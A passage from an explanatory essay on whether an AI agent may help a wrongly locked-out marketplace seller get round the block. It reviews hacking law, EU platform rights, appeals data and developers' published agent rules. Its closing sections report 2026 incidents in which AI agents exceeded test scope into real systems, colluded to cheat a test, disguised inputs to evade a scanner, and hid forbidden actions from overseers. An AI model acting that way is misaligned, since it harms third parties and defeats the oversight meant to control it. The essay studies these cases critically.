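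Her position changes if the marketplace expressly revokes her permission, for example in an unambiguous written notice that she receives and understands. Prosecutors may also cite a technical barrier as evidence that she knew she had no permission, even if the barrier failed to keep her out.

The policy still stands. A copy of the manual from May 2026 has the same text as in 2022, and Johnson cited it as current in October. It offers limited protection, though, because it only guides federal prosecutors and gives defendants no right they can enforce. It also has no effect on civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. A company can still sue a researcher whom the government would not prosecute, unless the company's own safe harbour rules out a lawsuit.

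### Copyright exemptions and AI research

The Justice Department took its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. The Register was advising on exemptions from section 1201, the rule against circumventing access controls on copyrighted works.

Section 1201 has a permanent exemption for security testing, but the tester needs authorization from the owner or operator of the computer. The Librarian of Congress also adopts temporary exemptions every three years. One of these, renewed in October 2024, lets researchers test the software on a lawfully acquired device without the manufacturer's permission, but they still need the owner's or operator's authorization to test anyone else's computer. So the seller may test the software in a smart lock she has bought, but she needs the marketplace's authorization to test its fraud system, which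 runs on the marketplace's servers.

In the same 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful output in generative AI models. The Register recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The Register accepted that the research was important but concluded that section 1201 wasn't preventing it. Researchers faced obstacles such as account suspensions, which came from developers' control over their own services, and an exemption would not have required them to reopen accounts.

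Researchers have therefore asked developers for voluntary promises. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on one such proposal, the speaker says some researchers avoid certain work because they fear breaking the terms of service and losing their accounts. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that developers' policies often discouraged it.

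HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. The protection covers attempts to probe a model's behaviour or bypass its safety measures.

A marketplace that adopts this safe harbour does not give everyone permission to probe its account locks, even though a fraud classifier is arguably an AI system. HackerOne's two safe harbours leave each programme's scope unchanged, and HackerOne does not mention fraud systems specifically. The marketplace could prevent misunderstanding by stating in its policy whether its fraud models are in scope.

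### Audits without an invitation

Some tests would be pointless if the researcher had to ask permission first. A company that discriminates could refuse, or behave better during the test.

The best-known US case on such tests concerns two computer scientists at Northeastern University who wanted to find out whether hiring websites' algorithms ranked candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare the rankings. This would break the rules against false information on the sites they named, which included LinkedIn and Monster. Fearing prosecution under the CFAA, they and others sued the government in 2016.

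The researchers planned to label every fake profile and job advert as not real, so that nobody wasted time on it. They would also pay any fees the sites charged and keep the load on the servers very small. Their university's ethics board had given approval.

Judge John Bates ruled for the plaintiffs in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), holding that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. He thought such terms give people poor warning that they may be committing a crime, and that a contrary ruling would in effect let each website write its own criminal law. Two years earlier, he had thought the plaintiffs' plan to create fictitious accounts did fall under the CFAA, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s case history.

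Bates found that the planned research was not a crime, so he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research. The researchers appealed anyway, because one trial judge's opinion would not stop the government from prosecuting them. They dropped the appeal after the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren*.

Auditors compare their work to the paired tests that investigators have long used to expose discrimination in housing and employment, and *Sandvig v. Sessions*, the 2018 ruling in the same case, also describes the two as similar. In a paired test, two people who differ only in race, for example, apply for the same flat. One rejected applicant can't tell whether her race was the reason, because she doesn't know how the landlord would have treated an otherwise identical person of another race. Klyman and colleagues make a related argument about AI companies,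 which they think should not be left to judge their own systems.

Platforms reply that they are entitled to decide who uses their property. The government made this argument for them, comparing a website to private land whose owner may exclude anyone. Bates found the comparison imperfect because the internet is open by nature and people constantly move between sites.

A better argument for platforms is the practical one that they can't easily tell an auditor's fake profile from a fraudster's, and a fraudster can also claim to be doing research. LinkedIn, Glassdoor and Monster gave evidence in the case about their efforts to remove false accounts. Bates admitted that the court was not well placed to predict what security risks such research might create.

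The Northeastern plan addresses much of this objection. Labels on the profiles protect other users, and an ethics board had reviewed the work. These safeguards partly replace the owner's consent, though the researchers chose them without the platform's input. An auditor who hid the profiles among real ones and answered to nobody would have a weaker case.

None of the websites had sent the researchers a notice to stay away, and Bates expressly left open what would happen if one did. If LinkedIn found the profiles, banned the researchers and told them to stop, coming back under new names would be much closer to evasion. Some people would still defend it if the audit had already found signs of serious discrimination, but it would be civil disobedience rather than an ordinary test. The ruling also did not affect civil liability.

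### Can regaining access count as testing?

An agent that gets the seller's account back by trying inputs until one works does many of the things a tester does. The two have little else in common:

| | Security test by agreement | Discrimination audit | Regaining the seller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The owner agrees in advance | No invitation, but no personal refusal | The marketplace has locked her out |
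| Purpose | Find a weakness so that the owner can repair it | Find out whether a platform treats groups differently | Get one shop trading again |
| Main beneficiary | The platform and its users | People who may face discrimination | The seller |
| Disclosure | Full report to the owner | Usually published results | Usually none, since the marketplace might lock the account again |

The Justice Department's definition excludes her agent for two reasons. The agent isn't accessing the marketplace "solely" to investigate a flaw, and it would use what it learned primarily to reopen her shop. Also, a tester who gets past a check has an answer and can stop, whereas the seller wants to use the account for as long as she can.

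Mixed motives don't disqualify every tester. Bounty hunters want money and academics want publications, but they earn these by reporting what they find. The seller benefits most if the marketplace never learns how her agent got in. One way to check her motive is to ask whether she would still want the test if the account would stay locked whatever the result.

If the agent gets in and then sends the marketplace a full report of the weakness it used, that is better than silence, because the marketplace can fix the weakness before a fraudster finds it. But the marketplace still hasn't consented, and if the seller keeps selling through the reopened account, her agent has still overridden the refusal. She would come closer to good faith if she stopped using the account and let the marketplace decide.

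Reporting a flaw can also make matters worse if the agent uses it as leverage, for example by writing that it has found a hole in the fraud system and will explain it once the marketplace reopens the shop. The Justice Department and HackerOne both give extortion as their example of bad-faith research.

An agent may also find a flaw by accident. While correcting a seller's address for her appeal, it might notice that the page shows another seller's bank details. It should stop there, avoid saving the details and report the problem to the marketplace's security contact. The seller it works for has done nothing wrong, and the agent can send the report without mentioning her appeal.

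A more appealing argument is that testing serves the public interest, because perhaps the marketplace wrongly locks out many people who have recently moved, and only outsiders will ever prove it. But proving it would require comparing many sellers who had moved with similar sellers who hadn't, and one seller's agent can't do that by reopening one account. The seller could help researchers make that comparison by giving them her records and the lock message, even if her shop stayed closed.

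### What agents have assumed about their scope

Even an authorized test requires the tester to stay within its limits. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had gone beyond the systems they were supposed to test. These incidents happened in security exercises run without the usual safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent would overstep in account recovery, but they show that an agent can misjudge or disregard its scope.

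After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

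The instructions in all four incidents told the model that it had no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. None of them stated which systems were in scope. In the three incidents that Anthropic has studied closely, the models reasoned about this differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach it and the name matched.
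- Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.
- An internal research model concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised that its target was real.

The research model may have been lucky. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually continued.

Anthropic also changed its account of what the models believed. In July it attributed the incidents largely to the models' sincere belief that the targets were part of the simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs, but not the work leading up to them, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Similarly, an agent already trying to reopen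 a shop might be too quick to interpret an account lock as a glitch.

Anthropic suggested in July that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The reruns of Opus 4.7 lend this some support, because the model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorization.

OpenAI's agents are a harder case because some of them recognised the problem. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes an agent's reasoning that acting against Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. They thought joining in would help them cheat on the test together, and they were generally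 inclined to help one another.

Giving an agent access to a system also does not authorize everything it could do there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The seller can also give her agent a written scope. She might allow it to read her account, correct her details and write to support, but forbid it to open new accounts or vary her details to see what passes. This would help with an agent that wrongly assumes it is allowed to act, as Opus 4.7 did. An agent that knows the limit and ignores it also needs a technical barrier, such as the record of denied effects that Lian and colleagues tested.

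## Whether a wrongly blocked user may work around the block

The seller could also let her agent use whatever means work to get back in. She may feel entitled to do this if she has done nothing wrong and nobody at the marketplace answers her. This would be self-help, which means enforcing her own claim without the marketplace's consent or a ruling. People accept self-help in some situations. A homeowner may usually cut branches that hang over her garden from next door, and few would blame the hiker in the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1978 example, who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard.

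### The argument for self-help

For the seller, the argument runs as follows:

1. She is entitled to the service.
2. The block is a mistake.
3. No appeal will work in a reasonable time.
4. Working around the block harms nobody.
5. She may therefore work around it, and her agent may help her.

People usually have good reasons to respect a refusal they disagree with. Whoever refused them may know something they don't, and will probably correct a mistake if told about it. Neither reason applies to a seller who knows she is innocent but can't get anyone to review her locked account. Obeying the lock protects no buyer and deprives her of her income, and the marketplace would presumably want her back if it knew the truth.

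Some documented cases come close to this. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Constantin reports that in March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

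Uber told some drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Nobody contacted them personally or heard their side, and they lost a significant amount of income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Some losses are not financial. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* describes a woman whose case Meta's AI closed without letting her appeal.

### What the user is entitled to

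Most marketplaces reserve the right to suspend an account they suspect of fraud. An honest seller may therefore have no contractual right to trade while the marketplace investigates her. If the marketplace breaks the contract, a court can award damages or perhaps order it to restore her account, but the breach doesn't normally entitle her to bypass the suspension herself.

A wrongly blocked seller may have a stronger claim to money buyers have paid for goods already delivered than to future sales. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can also demand a copy of their personal data, which would usually include their own photos, even from a platform that has permanently banned them.

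It also matters whether the service is essential. Living without a bank account is very hard, and EU law gives consumers who live legally in the EU a right to a basic one. Essential services also tend to have a regulator or an ombudsman, so the first premise is often strongest where the third is weakest. People like the Hansons are in a worse position, because their income depends on a service that the law doesn't treat as essential.

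### Whether the block is a mistake

The seller may know that she is innocent, but her agent has only her word for it, and nearly half of the blocked users on the invented platform could falsely tell the same story. Rightly suspended users do contest their suspensions. One user in the Netherlands asked Appeals Centre Europe to overturn a suspension by TikTok. TikTok supplied the post that had led to the suspension, which praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The centre upheld the suspension, as it did most of the suspensions it could review.

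A platform can also be right to block an account even when it wrongly blames the owner. Rodney had done nothing wrong, but blocking her accounts was probably sensible while hackers controlled them. A hijacker can also ask an agent to recover an account, and will claim to be the owner. Constantin mentions that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, which suggests how dangerous an overly trusting helper can be.

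### What EU law gives a blocked user

The third premise depends heavily on where the user lives. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people three main rights against platforms (Council of the EU, 2022).

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that suspends an account to give the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. A notice that cites only "unusual activity" would hardly be enough. But the duty covers only suspensions based on information the user provided, such as a listing that breaks the rules, and a marketplace might argue that a strange pattern of logins is not information the user provided.

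The article also makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the Act's preamble links to bots and fake accounts. This makes sense for real spammers, but when a classifier mistakes someone for a spammer, she may not get the explanation she needs to show that it was wrong.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 also lets them take the dispute to a certified independent body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its ruling doesn't bind the platform. Meta's message to Hanson was incomplete at best, since a user in Portugal can seek an outside review regardless of Meta's own process.

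Article 30 gives sellers extra protection. A marketplace must collect each trader's address and other details. If it has reason to believe that any of these are out of date, it must ask the trader to correct them, and suspend her if she doesn't. So if the seller was locked out because of her old address, an EU marketplace should have asked her for the new one first, and should let her trade again once she has supplied it. A 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users also requires platforms to give reasons for most suspensions.

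Article 22 of the GDPR adds a right that doesn't depend on what the user posted. It restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, a contract requires it, but then the person can usually demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer decides. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each driver's case by hand. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that these reviews were little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied, according to Fountain Court Chambers. The firm that computes a score may also have duties. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score can count as an automated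 decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer.

A package of proposed changes called the Digital Omnibus would have replaced Article 22's general prohibition. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to that change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states no longer contained it.

Users don't always get these rights in practice. As late as October 2026, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Meta was blocking the accounts of organisations and individuals without a clear explanation.

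### How appeals turn out

Internal appeals succeed 30% of the time across the EU. Tumblr's rate is 42%, or 47% without the 865 appeals that its parent company, Automattic, classed as duplicates. Some of those successes only altered the original decision rather than reversing it.

Independent bodies rule for users more often. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five of these bodies. One of them, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. Many users won because the platform had sent no information, but User Rights also disagreed with the platform in 72.1%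 of the cases it examined on substance.

Winning doesn't necessarily get the account back. Counting early corrections and rulings that the platform carried out, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. User Rights employees helped write the article and have an interest in presenting their employer's work as valuable, but these figures do little to support that.

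Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute, and two months without sales could put a small shop out of business. It also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so somebody in Rodney's position couldn't use it even if she lived in the EU, although few people need a fair hearing more. Hungary's dispute body has also rejected cases about accounts that platforms suspended after a hack, according to Eder and colleagues.

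Meta's spokesman told the New York Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If Meta is right, fewer people will need to appeal, but people the older tools have already locked out still need a way to get their accounts back.

The third premise is therefore true of only some users. TikTok users in the EU have a reasonable chance of getting help from an outside body, while Meta users often seem to have good reason to think nobody will help them.

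### The weaker position in the United States

No general US law requires a platform to explain a suspension or hear an appeal, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over accounts they close. A blocked user can use the platform's appeal form or follow any arbitration procedure in the terms. The user can also complain to the FTC or a state attorney general, but neither has to pursue individual cases.

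Some users have firmer rights. A lender that refuses credit must generally give specific reasons, and people can dispute errors in their credit reports. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, is similar to Article 30 of the DSA. It requires marketplaces to collect and verify the details of high-volume sellers. Before suspending a seller for not providing these details, a marketplace must notify her and give her ten days to respond. This requirement doesn't cover suspensions for suspected fraud.

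### When a bank may not explain

Banks sometimes keep silent because the law requires it. They have to report suspected money laundering to the authorities, and a customer who learned of the report could move the money or destroy evidence. US law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the transaction has been reported. In the UK, it is a crime to tip off a customer in a way that could harm an investigation.

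A UK bank that reports a suspicion generally has to hold the money until the authorities consent or seven working days pass without an answer. If they refuse in that time, the bank waits another 31 days, which a court can extend.

An unexplained block can be very hard on an honest customer. In *Squirrell v National Westminster Bank* (2005), the bank blocked a company's account and wouldn't say why. The judge had some sympathy for the company, since nobody had proved that it had done anything wrong, but he held that the bank had done what the law required.

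An account freeze is meant to stop money from moving while somebody investigates. An agent that moved the money anyway would defeat that purpose whenever the suspicion was correct, and the agent couldn't tell whether it was. This is true even when a bank customer has a strong claim to the service and has received no explanation, which is when working around the block seems most justified.

The rule concerns reports and investigations, but banks also close accounts for commercial or reputational reasons, so it doesn't justify every refusal to explain a closure. After the private bank Coutts decided to close the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023, he used a data access request to obtain internal papers, which showed that the bank had discussed his political views. An agent can help with such a request and with a complaint to an ombudsman, who may be able to examine material in confidence.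 The agent shouldn't pressure a support worker to reveal whether the bank has made a report, because answering could be a crime.

### The dispute over secret criteria

Platforms that hide their fraud criteria usually do so deliberately. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber told the Amsterdam court that disclosing information about its anti-fraud processes would let people circumvent them and would help its competitors. The worry about circumvention is reasonable, because Instagram's abusers quickly learned to get past a new warning notice.

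The court nevertheless rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The drivers had lost their work over accusations they couldn't examine. In 2021, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber, which didn't defend the case, to reinstate some drivers under Article 22. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) notes that one of their disputes concerned irregular trips that Uber's systems had associated with fraud.

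The Court of Justice of the European Union has since decided how companies should handle such conflicts. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the company must explain the decision well enough for the person to understand and challenge it. Companies should explain the algorithm rather than disclose it, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the ruling, *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025). If a company believes that a full answer would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the person may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains.

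How much an explanation helps a fraudster depends a good deal on how detailed it is. Suppose the seller's marketplace uses the invented scores from before, with 30 points for an address mismatch and a block at 50:

| What the marketplace tells her | What an honest seller can do with it | What a fraudster learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Unusual activity" | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| "We could not confirm your address. Please send proof." | Correct the address and prove it | That he needs convincing proof of an address |
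| "A mismatch adds 30 points, and we block at 50." | The same, once she knows the address is the problem | How many other warning signs he can afford |

The second message gives the seller nearly everything she needs. The exact numbers help her little, but they are useful to someone with several things to hide. Most blocked users would probably be happy with the second message, though platforms that defend secrecy often talk as if users were asking for the third.

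The numbers do matter to somebody checking whether the system treats a group of people unfairly, but a court or regulator can examine them without publishing them. Fraudsters could still pool the explanations sent to many accounts, though a request for proof limits what they gain.

Neither side has good evidence about the size of the effect. The DSA has applied to most platforms since February 2024, so researchers could check whether fraud rose after platforms began giving more specific reasons, but no public study seems to have done this. The appeal figures do show that platforms reverse many of their decisions, and specific reasons would help users find those mistakes sooner.

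### The people a workaround harms

A workaround can harm people who never hear about it. What one agent learns about a classifier can help fraudsters, and honest users are worse off when a platform tightens its rules in response to gaming.

Bans also protect particular people. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. She said he had harassed her through multiple accounts and stalked her offline. Meta disabled his account and others linked to him, and the Board agreed with the ban. If he asked an agent to help him return, he might tell it only that Meta had silenced him for his political opinions.

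The same case drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some had opened new accounts to pay for Meta's premium support and ask a person for help. They still couldn't get meaningful assistance, and some commenters said that Meta then disabled their new accounts for breaking the rule against returning after a ban.

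It is hard to blame somebody who opens an account only to reach a support worker and says so openly, because Meta had left them few alternatives. But opening the account was a genuine violation, which Meta could hold against people who may have been innocent until then. A locked-out seller who returns under her cousin's name takes the same risk. Under Article 20, a platform must reverse a suspension if the complaint shows that the user's conduct doesn't warrant it, and this is harder to argue once she has evaded the suspension.

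### Whether a user's right extends to her agent

Suppose all four premises hold for a user who can't reach her own money, needs it for medicine today, and can't get anyone at the bank to answer the phone. She may be morally justified in working around the block, much like Feinberg's hiker. She should still tell the bank what she did as soon as she can, just as the hiker should leave a note and pay for the damage.

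Even if a wrongly blocked user may work around the block, it doesn't follow that her agent may do it for her. People can usually delegate what they have a right to do, but her justification rests on facts that she knows and the agent doesn't. The hiker knows there is a blizzard, but a company that broke into cabins for anyone who reported one would sometimes be helping burglars.

The invented platform gives a rough idea of the effect. If an agent works around the block for everyone who claims to be innocent, it restores 4,975 honest accounts and 4,500 abusive ones. If each honest user gains *b* and each abusive account does harm *h*, the policy does more good than harm only if

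4,975 × *b* > 4,500 × *h*,

so *h* has to be less than about 1.1 times *b*. One fraudster can cheat dozens of buyers, so this condition will often fail. If the agent could turn away 80% of the abusive users without rejecting any honest ones, it would restore only 900 abusive accounts, and *h* could be as much as 5.5 times *b*. But the agent would have to judge mostly from documents that its principal supplies, and fraudsters would soon learn which ones it accepts.

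One reply is that a policy of refusing to help users work around blocks leaves 4,975 innocent people locked out. This harm is real, and developers should acknowledge it. It is a reason to make agents much better at appeals than most people are. An agent can help all 9,475 users appeal without deciding which of them are honest, because the platform makes that decision and has evidence the agent lacks.

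Similarly, a lawyer can defend a client whose innocence she can't verify, since the court will weigh the evidence. But she may not forge a document for him, even if she is certain that he is innocent and that the court is about to convict him.

### What the agent can do within the process

The agent can collect the lock message, the date it arrived, proof of the new address, the paid invoice and records of recent deliveries. Then it can draft a short appeal for the seller to approve. The appeal should separate what the documents prove from what she claims, because the agent can't vouch for her claims. If she lives in the EU, the appeal can ask for the statement of reasons under Article 17 and point out that the marketplace must ask for a new address before it suspends her over an old one.

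Article 12 of the DSA also requires platforms to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. An agent that keeps reaching chatbots can cite the article and ask for a person.

The seller has several routes in the EU, and the agent can keep track of the deadlines:

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the marketplace | The marketplace, not by automation alone | At least six months to file; no fixed date for an answer | The company reviews its own decision |
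| Out-of-court dispute body | An independent certified body | Usually 90 days to decide, at most 180 | The marketplace may ignore the ruling |
| Request for personal data | The marketplace, then a data protection authority if she complains | One month to answer, or up to three for complex requests | May explain the lock without lifting it |
| Court | A judge | Depends on the country and the claim | Expensive and often slow |

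The agent should check that a dispute body covers the platform before preparing a submission. Appeals Centre Europe handles six social media services and no marketplaces, and User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible. If the marketplace ignores its duties, she can also complain to the national regulator that enforces the DSA.

Repeated appeals can also backfire. Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Duplicates already made up a tenth of Tumblr's appeals, and an agent can produce them far faster than a person. If thousands of agents resubmit their appeals every morning, the few human reviewers will have even less time for each case. The seller's agent should send one complete appeal and write again only when it has new evidence or a deadline has passed.

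## What developers tell agents to do, and what agents do

The developer of the seller's agent trains it and sets its rules, and so largely determines whether it actually sends one appeal and then waits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules relevant to locked accounts, though none seems to have written a rule specifically about them.

### OpenAI's chain of command

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised it on October 29, 2026 around five values. They ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care.

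Faithfulness includes a chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model follows when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build products on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by both. The marketplace is not part of this chain. Text on a website has no authority over the model by default, because anybody can write "ignore your user" on a web page. The lock message therefore has no authority over the seller's agent, but it is still evidence of what the marketplace has decided.

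The agent's reasons to respect that decision come from the other values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the people affected and following social and professional norms. A secretary who tried forty combinations of her employer's details on a bank's login page would break those norms even if the bank had no rule against it. Concern for outsiders predates the update, since OpenAI (2025) had already listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" among the Spec's goals.

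*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. Users can't override the Spec's highest-level rules, and the new text lists violations of applicable law among the things these rules should prevent. It also includes an instruction not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This resembles Lian and colleagues' rule that a denial should cover the effect as well as the refused call. But the instruction appears alongside advice on following instructions in letter and spirit, so it probably concerns restrictions set by OpenAI, a business or the user, and may not cover a marketplace's lock.

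One change slightly loosens the rules by letting users override the requirement to control and communicate side effects, which used to be a highest-level rule. Mowshowitz regrets this, though when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change made little difference in practice. The seller could now tell her agent not to worry about side effects, but the marketplace and its other users, who would bear some of them, have not agreed to this.

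OpenAI wants the model to check with the user when a request is ambiguous or when she might not endorse it on reflection. If she says "Get my shop back, whatever it takes", for example, the agent could point out that she may permanently lose her first account if it opens a second, and ask what she wants it to do.

In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. By similar reasoning, an agent shouldn't exempt its user from a fraud system because it judges the system unjust. This is how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company acknowledging that they "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

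### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, relies more on character and judgement than the Model Spec does. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a conscientious professional who follows relevant laws and policies and doesn't harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

The same version discusses obstacles Claude meets during long tasks, such as a denied permission. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of convincing itself that a safeguard doesn't apply, and considers it much better to report that a task can't be done than to subvert the safeguard. This is the published rule closest to the seller's situation, but it leaves open whether another company's fraud filter counts as a safeguard.

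Both companies also warn against assuming a situation is only a test. The constitution advises Claude "to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). OpenAI's Spec tells models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise.

Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers, forbids people banned from Claude from returning through another account, the last of the seller's six options. The policy has no similar rule about other companies' bans, though its rules on fraud and unauthorized access would cover the worst cases.

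Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy comes closer to a general rule. The December 2024 version forbids using Google's models to circumvent "abuse protections", under a heading that covers other companies' services as well as Google's. Its example is someone manipulating a model to break Google's own policies, so Google may not have been thinking of marketplaces.

Developers give more specific instructions about CAPTCHAs. At its launch in January 2025, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator was supposed to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Later that year, Google let businesses require its computer-using model to refuse high-risk actions, such as bypassing a CAPTCHA, or to ask for confirmation first. Anthropic's crawler, which collects training data, doesn't access pages behind a login or a CAPTCHA, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude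 Mythos Preview. But this is little guide to what an agent should do, because a crawler has no user who could solve the puzzle.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties | Consider foreseeable consequences and the people affected | Do not harm or deceive them for a principal | Customers may not disrupt other companies' services |
| Laws and terms | Users can't waive legal limits; no specific rule on websites' terms apparent | Follow relevant laws, standards and policies | Customers may not break the law |
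| Side effects | Control and report them, unless the user overrides this | Take special care before destructive actions | Businesses can require confirmation of high-risk actions |
| CAPTCHAs | Operator handed them to the user (2025) | No specific rule for agents apparent | A high-risk action (2025) |
| Returning to the user | When a request is unclear or she might regret it | When the task can't be done within the safeguards | When an action needs confirmation |
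| Other companies' anti-abuse systems | No specific rule apparent | No specific rule apparent | General ban on circumventing abuse protections |

These rules settle the clearest cases. An agent that gives a false address or copies the cousin's documents deceives a third party, which Anthropic's constitution rules out, as the law often does. The rules are much less helpful when every input is true. None of them specifies how many retries are allowed, explains how to treat a vague message such as "unusual activity", or forbids an agent from submitting eight combinations of the seller's real details.

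### Agents that knew they were evading

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When a scanner rejected an input, the model disguised the input to get it through. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to circumvent the scanner.

Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped at such obstacles and returned to the user, partly because they were less capable. In another test, the user told the new model to post its results only on an internal channel, while a public benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The new model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then posted publicly. Earlier models gave up on the public submission because they were less persistent and didn't find a way past the restrictions. Likewise,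 an agent may leave the seller's lock alone only because it can't get past it.

Anthropic found a similar case in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. After a safety check blocked one of its actions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to get around it, but a second check stopped the attempt. The model occasionally tried to work around obstacles after being explicitly warned not to.

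Such statements are useful because they remove the main excuse for a workaround, which is that the agent mistook a refusal for a malfunction. A developer who reads the logs may learn whether the agent wrote "she moved in March" or "this one might pass". The full-disclosure criterion leads to the same conclusion in the OpenAI case, because the disguised input could succeed only if the scanner failed to recognise it.

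That model evaded the scanner even though it was open with the user. Anthropic similarly found no attempt by its models to conceal evidence of their out-of-scope intrusions. An agent can therefore be completely honest with the seller about what it is doing and still deceive the marketplace.

A developer also can't rely on an agent to disclose every evasion. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hide actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden. Measurements of the model's internal activity during these attempts showed signs associated with concealment, even when its written reasoning was ambiguous. Penalising an agent for writing "I am getting around the check" might teach it to omit the sentence but keep getting around the check.

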